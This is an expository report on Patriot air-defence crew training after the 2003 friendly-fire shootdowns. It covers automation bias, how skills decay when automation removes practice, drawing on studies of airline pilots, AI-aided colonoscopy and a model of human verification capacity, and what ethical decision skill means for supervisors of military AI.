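The laboratory's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) summarises the diagnosis under two headings. "Undisciplined automation" meant that designers had automated every function they could and left the rest to the operators, without considering whether people could do it well. "Automation misuse" meant automation bias among the crews. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, because it traced their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

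Some of those decisions concerned training. Hawley says that after the 1991 war the Army put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, and is therefore not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, separately recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with events they had not been briefed on.

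### Routine and adaptive expertise

In their 2006 analysis of Patriot training, Hawley and colleagues distinguished routine expertise, the ability to perform reliably in situations that training has covered, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise and handle situations that it has not. If a ballistic missile appears on the screen, a crew with routine expertise can check the track, choose a launcher and engage the missile correctly. A crew with adaptive expertise might also notice that no other radar has detected the missile, suspect interference, and hold fire while the assistant calls battalion. Crews need routine expertise first, because people who are still looking for the right switch have no attention left to judge whether the track makes sense.

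Army training usually sets a standard for each task, such as completing it within a certain time and without errors. This works for setting up a launcher, where the steps come in a fixed order. In an air battle, each step depends on what has just happened, and several sequences can work equally well. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet every task standard and still be "clueless" about how to fight the battle. Bringing a launcher to ready and using automatic mode against ballistic missiles are both correct procedures, and an examiner who tested them separately could have passed both, but the combination was fatal in the F/A-18 case. Hawley and colleagues therefore want standards for the whole job, based on performance in benchmark scenarios of known difficulty.

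They also found that much of the training in Patriot units was free play, in which crews fought simulated battles without close supervision or much feedback. In deliberate practice, by contrast, an expert watches closely, stops to correct particular mistakes, and explains why a decision was good or bad, and then the trainee tries again. The explanation matters because a bad decision can turn out well. In free play, a crew that fires at an unidentified track and happens to hit an enemy missile may conclude that it did the right thing. An instructor would ask what evidence the crew had when it fired.

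Hawley and colleagues say that for this job "the scenario is the curriculum". Crews learn from the events the simulator presents, so they get no practice in spotting a false track if no scenario contains one. Instructors need several scenarios for each skill, because trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to game it. Adding the events of 2003 to the simulator is therefore not enough. Trainees would learn to recognise those particular faults as one more drill and would still be unprepared for a different fault.

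Hawley and Mares give a psychological reason for wanting so much variety. Experts under time pressure usually recognise a pattern from experience, think of the action that normally goes with it, and quickly imagine how it would turn out, rather than listing and comparing options. Someone who has seen only genuine missiles on the screen has no pattern for a false one. Automation can make such patterns harder to learn because the computer filters out some of the raw information people would learn them from. Hawley and colleagues left open whether trainees should first learn the job on less automated equipment.

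### How much practice the job takes

Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become a beginning expert in a complex skill. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours, depending on what they mean by "expert". A US tactical control officer could qualify after about eight months, which at Norman's pace is roughly 1,700 hours. An assistant could qualify after about nine months, but more than half of the initial 19-week course dealt with maintenance.

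Israel took at least 31 months to train a Patriot tactical control officer, alternating courses with service in a unit. Its operators also had to pass regular practical examinations, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. American air traffic controllers, who supervise busy airspace but don't fire weapons, needed 28 to 40 months to qualify fully. Their academy had about two instructors for each student, one to coach and one to check skills.

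These comparisons suggest that the American course was short, but they don't establish how long it should have been. Norman's estimate covers complex skills in general. Hawley and colleagues did not measure how Patriot crews improved with each hundred hours of practice, and they don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have the right answer. More hours of the same drills might have achieved little. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a Patriot unit prepare to test new software meant to fix problems from the war. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

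### What Patriot soldiers consider most harmful

More than a decade later, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. Each soldier ranked eight common supervision problems, drawn from earlier research, by how much they could harm a mission, then explained the ranking. The researchers also observed training and the reviews that followed it. The table gives the average scores, where 8 is the most harmful.

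| Problem | What it means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of the system | Not knowing how it works, what its limits are or what one's own inputs do to it | 6.9 |
| Failure to combine critical information | Losing track of the situation because the pieces don't come together | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role | Not knowing how one's job fits into the wider battle | 5.1 |
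| Attentional tunnelling | Concentrating on one thing and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | Not knowing what the system is doing now or will do next | 4.3 |
| Track identification | Difficulty identifying an object when the information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | Accepting the system's recommendation without critical thought | 3.0 |
| Double-hatting | Managing the system's settings and controlling its fire at the same time | 2.8 |

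Automation bias ranked second from last, although the laboratory had blamed it for the shootdowns. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily that they wouldn't accept the computer's answer without question. They may be right, which would mean the training had worked. But people with automation bias would probably say this too, because accepting a wrong answer feels the same as accepting a right one. The study can't show whether the soldiers were right, because it recorded their opinions and didn't test how often they accepted false tracks.

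The soldiers may also have regarded automation bias as a result of other problems. An operator who doesn't understand how a maintenance fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt what the radar shows. Drzymala and colleagues similarly found that missing knowledge could cause automation bias. If so, telling crews not to trust the computer too much will do little good unless they also learn when it is likely to be wrong. The warrant officers, who are the Army's technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than other soldiers, perhaps because they knew more ways the system could fail. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, though.

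Mode awareness and track identification also ranked in the lower half. Together with automation bias, these problems best describe what happened in 2003. Some soldiers dismissed mode awareness because training already covered it, and most saw little difficulty in track identification as long as crews followed procedure. Perhaps the Army had fixed the problems it knew about. But the soldiers' confidence in procedure is not very reassuring, because the Tornado's crew had also acted within the rules.

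Drzymala and colleagues define supervisory control in air defence as five abilities: understanding how the mission, the system and the crew's roles fit together, setting up the system to suit the mission, monitoring and interpreting its data correctly, responding appropriately, and adapting when conditions change. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case responded promptly to the track but did not understand what the system would do next.

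The researchers identified six key skills behind these abilities: crew resource management, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation and vigilance. Situational awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The six skills overlap a good deal, and track identification alone drew on all of them, so they are more useful for checking that a course covers everything than for dividing it into six lessons.

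Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory skill, to use alongside results such as whether the crew destroyed the missile.
- Teach operators why the system behaves as it does as well as which buttons to press.
- Give trainees an early picture of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
- Have crews discuss the distant consequences of their actions, using scenarios away from the console.
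- Teach crew resource management before crews start practising together, so that they don't have to work out their methods by trial and error.
- Teach which information crews need for situational awareness and who can supply it.
- Train operators in each other's roles before they deploy.

The interviews most strongly support teaching soldiers why the system behaves as it does. Soldiers ranked poor understanding of the system as the most harmful problem, and said they had learned much of what they knew about it by studying alone, often on deployment. But the researchers did not test any of the seven changes, so the interviews can't show which would prevent mistakes.

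### A test of better decision training

The Army Research Institute had already tried one remedy. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, first observed existing training and found it still mostly procedural. In only about half of the simulated battles they watched did crews have to decide anything beyond the order of tasks. When a crew did badly, trainers often reran the same scenario or a close variant, and the crew tended to repeat the same procedure.

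Graves and colleagues then built a computer course that gave trainees many decisions to make in a short time. Its five modules were set in a fictional war in the south-eastern United States. Trainees looked at a series of radar images, chose what to do and marked the information that had influenced them. They might have to decide, for example, whether to repair a fault at once or deal with approaching aircraft first. The software compared their answers with those of a panel of Patriot experts.

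Twenty soldiers tried the course in a single session at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Their average scores were 76 per cent on the beginners' module, 64 per cent on the intermediate one, and 53, 42 and 48 per cent on the three advanced ones. The decline shows that the later modules were harder. The scores are little evidence of how much the soldiers learned, because they took no equivalent test beforehand and there was no comparison group.

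Afterwards, the soldiers rated their own skills as they had been before the course and as they were now. They reported statistically significant improvement in six of 11 areas, mostly to do with setting priorities and anticipating events. The six did not include dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the ability most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. Its average rating rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, and with so few soldiers the test could easily have missed a real gain. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the course improved decisions in real operations, but they did show that soldiers can practise these decisions without a classified simulator.

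The experts rarely agreed on every aspect of a battle, so the software scored trainees by how close they came to the experts' consensus. Some soldiers disputed the "right" answers, partly because their units followed different procedures. Graves and colleagues suggest that trainees discuss such disagreements with an instructor. This seems sensible, since a supervisor who can explain a different answer may understand the problem better than one who guesses the consensus.

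### How the Navy did it differently

The US Navy's comparable weapon is Aegis, a combat system that tracks and engages aircraft and missiles from warships. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the Army managed Patriot and the Navy managed Aegis. They describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. They attribute the difference to doctrine, procedures, training and certification, and conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its work through such choices.

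The Navy rethought its training after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Hawley and Mares, Navy researchers concluded that Aegis operators needed adaptive decision-making skills and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. The Army's investigators reached much the same conclusions about Patriot after 2003, so the Army could have learned them from the Navy before Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft.

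But a bias against automation can also cause harm. Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as an example, and warn that accidents remain possible when people are under stress. The comparison also doesn't show that Navy training produces fewer errors, because accidental shootdowns are too rare to compare rates, and a warship's crew and a Patriot battery work in different conditions.

### Whether training can make up for poor monitoring

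People are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and training may not change that. Their attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and if they haven't been following events, they need time to catch up when something does happen. On this view, the Army should put its effort into designing systems that don't depend on a person's vigilance.

Hawley accepts much of this. After more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job.

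Hawley nevertheless argues that design cannot replace expertise. After the war, the Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which stops Patriot from firing until an operator explicitly consents. This is a clear improvement on putting launchers in standby, because readying a launcher no longer amounts to an order to fire. But an operator who can't tell a false track from a real one may consent to both. Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The laboratory's team was also mildly surprised to find that design changes created new training needs, because crews had to learn new ways of using the system.

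Designers also cannot always require a person to approve each shot. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, people may not have time to do so, and Hawley supports a high level of automation for such attacks. The supervisor then needs the expertise to decide before an attack whether conditions justify automatic mode.

Hawley sets three conditions for using these weapons prudently. Users must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. They must also develop a high level of expertise by working through hard cases. Finally, developers must be able to change the design when tests with real crews reveal problems. The Pentagon's usual process makes this difficult because most serious testing happens when the system is nearly finished.

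Watching is a separate task from judging. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, nobody missed an alarm, although General Vane described the problem as one of vigilance. The tactical director noticed the track and acted on it, but misunderstood what the order would do. Better training in the system's modes could have prevented this, as could a display warning that a ready launcher would fire immediately. Training is less likely to help with long watches. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators typically work periods of 12 to 24 hours on deployment but rarely practise such long monitoring beforehand. Training could include shifts of that length, but shorter shifts on deployment would probably help more.

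### What changed after 2003

Besides adding Weapon Safe, the Army responded by changing the chain of command so that more people checked engagement decisions. The Air Force kept the authority to approve Patriot shots. Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 to their scenarios and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

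Units preparing to deploy also faced a demanding check. Graves and colleagues watched a specialist team put crews through three or four simulated battles a day, each followed by a review. The team could introduce new problems during a battle and change later scenarios to work on a crew's weaknesses. This was much closer to deliberate practice than the free play of the early 2000s, although the assessment still focused on procedures.

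The larger reform the laboratory wanted made little progress. The laboratory and the Army's Air Defense School had demonstrated a course based on deliberate practice, with experienced soldiers as instructors, and the laboratory reported good results. According to Armed Forces Journal, units could then get the extra training equipment, but few people pursued the teaching method, which the laboratory considered more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they could become expert. By 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

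In 2017 Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer and that most changes were additions to the old curriculum. Crews in software tests still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. Two years later, Drzymala and colleagues still recommended that the Army teach operators why the system behaves as it does and develop standard measures of their supervisory skills. It is unclear how far the Army has acted on this since. The Army was already planning to connect Patriot with other radars and missile launchers in a single network. This would give supervisors more information for checking a doubtful track, but also more equipment whose faults they would have to understand.

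## How skills fade when automation removes the practice

The Patriot crews of 2003 went to war with too little training. A longer course would not have solved the problem permanently, because supervisors spend months or years after training watching a machine do the work they learned to do. During that time, some of their skills fade much faster than others.

### Four reasons for missing the same error

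Suppose an air-defence computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the supervisor lets the shot go ahead. An investigator can see that the supervisor didn't object, but not why, and each possible reason calls for a different remedy. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish three: the supervisor's skill has deteriorated, the supervisor is an expert who hasn't followed the situation, or the supervisor defers to the machine. Kiernan adds a fourth, that the supervisor never had the skill.

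A supervisor who could once tell an aircraft's flight path from a missile's may lose that skill after two years of leaving the task to the computer. Refresher practice should help, provided that it requires the supervisor to make that judgement and isn't just another briefing.

A supervisor who joined after the computer took over this work may never have learned to do it. Kiernan points out that going back to manual control restores a skill only if the person had it to begin with. This supervisor needs a full course with many cases and feedback on each. (Moral deskilling, the counterpart for ethical decisions, likewise covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it.)

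An expert may also lose track of the situation, for instance by spending ten minutes on a radio fault while a friendly patrol turns for home. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. Higher levels of automation reduced people's workload but left them less aware of the situation and more likely to miss a failure. People doing several tasks at once were slower to take back control. Better handovers, fewer competing tasks and a display of recent events might help an expert who has lost track of the situation, but more practice at classifying tracks would not.

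Finally, the supervisor may have the skill and know the situation but accept the computer's label anyway. This is automation bias. Gan and Gan cite research showing that experts are prone to it and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Changing the procedure looks more promising, for example by requiring the supervisor to classify the track before the screen shows the computer's answer.

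An instructor could distinguish these cases by presenting the same track again later, with the label hidden and plenty of time. Supervisors who get it right have the skill, and the instructor can test them again with the false label restored. Those who then get it wrong are probably deferring to the label, while the others probably lost track of the situation the first time. If supervisors fail even without the label, the instructor needs old test scores to determine whether they ever had the skill. An armed force that keeps no scores therefore can't tell decay from a gap in its original training.

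### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. The paper describes the pattern that the Army's investigators later found in Patriot, in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but the automation has removed the practice that would prepare them to do so.

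Experienced operators can move a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of only monitoring, the same people may overcorrect, so that the output swings above and below the target. They can't easily tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. This loss of skill matters because operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual.

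Knowledge fades too. People recall things more easily if they use them often, and Bainbridge argued that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Former manual operators were running many of the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills the next generation would not have. The same could happen with weapons. Former pilots' success in supervising a new drone is little evidence of how well people who have never flown will do ten years later.

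Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act at once can't do this. Laboratory studies have also shown that people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens, so operators can't make up for the lost preparation by watching more carefully.

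Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Since simulators can't cover unforeseen faults, training would also have to teach general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An organisation looking for savings will be tempted to spend the least on training for these systems, because they hardly ever fail and so seem to need it least.

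### How fast people lose unused skills

Bainbridge argued from plant experience and a few experiments. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) later pooled 189 results from 53 articles, then dropped 11 outliers. Most of the studies tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores normally vary). After a loss of that size, a typical trainee would score below about five-sixths of people who had just finished the course.

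Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviation and speed by 0.32. These losses are a concern for supervisors, whose work consists largely of making accurate judgements.

The headline figure, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, deserves less weight because it rests on three results, and the detailed figures put their average at 1.27. The losses also don't grow steadily with time. They averaged about 1.5 standard deviations in the second week but 0.65 between one and three months, probably because the studies at each interval tested different tasks. Laboratory studies produced 88 per cent of the results. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that about 92 per cent of newly trained people would do better than the average person tested more than a year later. Arthur and colleagues wrote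 instead that after a year the average person performed at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. These skills had a physical component, so the figures are only a rough guide for someone who mostly reads a screen and makes judgements. If the accuracy of such judgements fades at the same rate, a supervisor with one refresher a year would spend nearly half the year with less than half of the original gain.

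### Airline pilots

People in these studies stopped practising altogether, but supervisors work alongside the machine every day and might keep their skills by following what it does. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with and without various automatic systems.

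The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived. While arriving at the airport on autopilot, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on one of 48 occasions. When they flew by hand, without the display that shows a pilot how to steer, they did so on five of 48. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which they had all once learned to do. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still remembered how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out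 where the aircraft was and decide what should happen next.

The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made an altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five never compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who had checked. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. A weapon supervisor could notice that a track looks odd and still fail to find out why before the missile launches.

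Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect this training covers only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues interpret the results as skill loss through disuse. This is plausible for navigation, which all 16 pilots said they had practised thoroughly in their original training. But there were no earlier scores for comparison, and three pilots did not report much initial training in handling puzzling instrument readings, so those three may never have learned to do it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight gradually lose the skill, but the correlations would look much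 the same if those pilots had only lost track of the situation during the test.

### Doctors working without their AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors detect growths in the bowel once an AI aid is off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

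In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In unaided examinations over roughly the next three months, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a difference in patients, workload or season might explain part of the fall. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues say only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance declines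 after they use AI.

Lack of practice also seems an odd explanation for doctors who never stopped doing unaided examinations. They may instead have got used to a marker pointing out each growth, and searched less actively without it. That would be closer to automation bias than to a lost skill, and a refresher course might not fix it.

A Norwegian follow-up found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it, and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent,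 which was no better or worse than their starting rate after adjustment for differences between the patients.

The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a modest decline. It counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in the laboratory, and three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Still, it followed the doctors for longer than the Polish study did, and its comparison was planned in advance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also doesn't support Bainbridge's worry about people who learn with the automation already in place. Doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later independent work, though the study compared only six doctors.

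The case that AI causes lasting skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore weak at present, but that is no reason to expect the same of autonomous weapons. A doctor with an AI aid still gets most of the practice, steering the camera and looking at every part of the bowel, whereas the supervisor of a weapon that finds and selects its own targets may do none of the searching.

### How rarely a supervisor meets an error

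If a machine rarely makes mistakes, its supervisor gets little practice at catching them. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 engagements on average, and each engagement is independent of the others. The chance that a supervisor who oversees 500 engagements will have no serious mistakes to catch is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent.

Out of 100 such supervisors, about 61 would never encounter an error, 30 would encounter exactly one, and nine would encounter two or more. If engineers made the machine ten times more reliable, about 95 would never encounter one. Real errors also tend to cluster, because the same jamming or decoy can fool a system many times in one night. A few supervisors might encounter many errors while even more encountered none. A supervisor who encounters an error without noticing it also learns nothing from it.

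### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, have modelled what an organisation might do about this. In their model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. For a weapon, the checker could be software that compares each proposed target with the known positions of friendly aircraft. The people's ability to find errors without it is their capacity, which changes from one period to the next by a simple rule:

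future capacity = surviving capacity + newly effective practice and training

Gan and Gan add together the evidence that human skill and the checker each provide about whether something is wrong. People catch more errors as the total evidence grows, but with diminishing returns. For people with very little skill, Gan and Gan's formula implies that one extra unit of skill raises the share of errors caught from about 53 to 64 per cent with a weak checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent with a very good one. An organisation therefore has much less reason to pay for that extra unit when the checker is very good, although the same unit would raise detection from about 21 to 37 per cent if the checker failed.

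Gan and Gan calculated how much practice an organisation would keep if it wanted to minimise the total cost of training and undetected errors. They did this for checkers at three levels of quality, each of which fails after working well for a long time.

| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
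|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error, so it isn't being careless. Over the long run it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent with the worst checker, so the better technology helps on average. During failures, though, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 per cent, against 23.0 per cent with the worst.

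In war, the average may be the wrong measure, because an enemy who can jam the checker will attack when it is down. Gan and Gan make the same point about any attacker who can choose when to attack. They also show that an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm from its errors keeps much less skill. With the middle checker, it catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 per cent. An armed force may be in a similar position when its mistakes kill foreign civilians.

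With the best checker, keeping people skilled enough to catch at least half of all errors at any time would add only about 15 per cent to the organisation's costs. People could also reject more of the machine's work while the checker was down. If they wrongly rejected 20 per cent of sound decisions instead of 5 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5 per cent. That may be acceptable in an office, but in a missile attack it would mean holding fire against one real missile in five.

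### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

An organisation might plan to let skills fade and retrain its people when the checker fails. Gan and Gan show with a simple example why this leaves a gap. People need a capacity of 1 to do the job, 90 per cent of their capacity survives each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Taking a period to be a month, the calculation goes as follows:

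1. The checker fails and training starts the same day. It will not help for four months, so the existing staff must cover the decisions due now and after one, two and three months.
2. If they start with a capacity of exactly 1, it falls to 0.9 after one month, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. They are good enough for the first decision only.
3. Whatever they start with, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of it will be left at the fourth decision.
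4. That remainder has to be at least 1, so they must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. Their capacity then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.

The organisation therefore needs about 37 per cent more capacity than the job requires, and must have it before a failure. If training took eight months to work, it would need more than twice the required capacity. It could manage with less if trainees were already about to finish their course, if checking by hand quickly restored people's skills, or if the failure was sure to be short. For a supervisor facing one false track, the failure may last less than a minute. That leaves no time to retrain, so the supervisor must already have the skill when the track appears.

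These numbers are all illustrative. Gan and Gan did not measure the 10 per cent loss or the four-period delay, and the detection figures in the table come from a separate simulation in which people lose 15 per cent of their skill each period. They assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that everyone knows what kind of error to look for. Their central result also depends on the checker substituting for human skill. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and organisations using them would have reason to keep more skill.

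For weapons, the model's most important assumption is that somebody recognises the failure. When Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile, the crew got no alarm to signal that they should start relying on their own judgement. The model also leaves out automation bias and losing track of the situation, so a real crew might do worse than it predicts. Gan and Gan propose tests that would reveal silent failures and measure how fast skill fades, but nobody has yet shown the whole chain, from a better checker to less practice to missed errors, in a working organisation.

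### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

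Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But three take-offs and landings don't require a pilot to navigate without the flight computer or work out which altimeter is wrong. The 747 pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and still had trouble with both.

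A regulator may not know how much relevant practice people get. In 2013 the US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so, and that it had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient in manual flight.

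The reactor rules are the better model for weapon supervisors because they combine regular work with tests, emergency practice and a supervised return to duty. Israel's Patriot force used part of this approach by taking operators who failed an examination off alert duty. But a minimum number of shifts does not guarantee practice, since a supervisor can spend 12 hours at a console without having to judge whether the machine is right. A minimum for supervisors would have to count the judgements they make without seeing the machine's answer, and Gan and Gan would base that number on how many errors the supervisors must be able to catch.

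## What an ethical decision skill is, and whether automation erodes it

In the studies of pilots and doctors, an instructor could check the answers, such as whether an altimeter was faulty. Some of a weapon supervisor's hardest decisions are moral as well as technical, such as whether to let a lawful attack go ahead. Automation might take away practice in these decisions too. How much that matters depends on what the skill consists of and where people learn it.

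### Four components

An ethical decision skill is the practised ability to notice a moral issue, judge it and act on the judgement under real conditions. The psychologist James Rest divided ethical behaviour into four components, which Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, applies to officers who use military AI. Suppose a drone asks permission to attack a parked missile launcher:

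- **Sensitivity** is noticing the issue. The supervisor sees people queuing at a water tap beside the launcher.
- **Judgement** is working out what to do. The supervisor decides that the likely deaths would be excessive, because the launcher has already fired its missiles.
- **Motivation** is putting that judgement ahead of other aims, such as pleasing a commander who wants the launcher destroyed by nightfall.
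- **Character**, in Rest's narrow sense, is the strength to follow through. The supervisor still refuses when the commander repeats the demand over the radio.

Failing at any one of these may lead a supervisor to approve the same attack. More lessons on the law would mainly help a supervisor whose judgement failed. Kuennen argues that rules can help people reach a judgement but can't make them notice everything that matters or do what they have decided. The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy nevertheless focused most people's ethics training on understanding the issues and obeying regulations.

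According to Kuennen, the other three components depend partly on whether officers feel responsible for what they do with AI. This is a particular problem at high levels of autonomy, because a supervisor who didn't choose the target may not feel responsible for the attack.

### Law, character and tactical skill

Knowing the law is not enough to make ethical decisions. As Elke Schwarz writes in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells an example. In 2004 Paul Scharre, then a US Army Ranger, was with a sniper team near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six approached with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. Scharre believed that the law of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting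 her, even when they later discussed how the mission had failed. Lawyers might dispute his reading of the law, but the team didn't have to settle that question to know that shooting her would be wrong.

Philosophers have long disagreed about other cases, such as the "naked soldier", an enemy who is a lawful target but happens to be bathing or enjoying the sun. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes no position on whether it is right to shoot him, but points out that a targeting system could identify him correctly and still miss what would make a person hesitate. A skilled supervisor would notice the ethical question, whichever way they decided.

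Good character isn't enough either. A kind and honest supervisor who has only practised checking whether people on the screen are enemies may not notice that one of them has dropped his rifle and is trying to surrender. Another supervisor might notice the surrender but stop the attack only because the system records everything. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, would say that the second supervisor has moral skill but not virtue, which also requires acting for the right reasons.

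The My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed people in two Vietnamese hamlets, shows how ethical skill differs from tactical skill. Hugh Thompson, who was flying a helicopter in support, realised what was happening and landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Many pilots could have made that landing, but Thompson also had the ethical skill to see that it was needed and to act against his own side.

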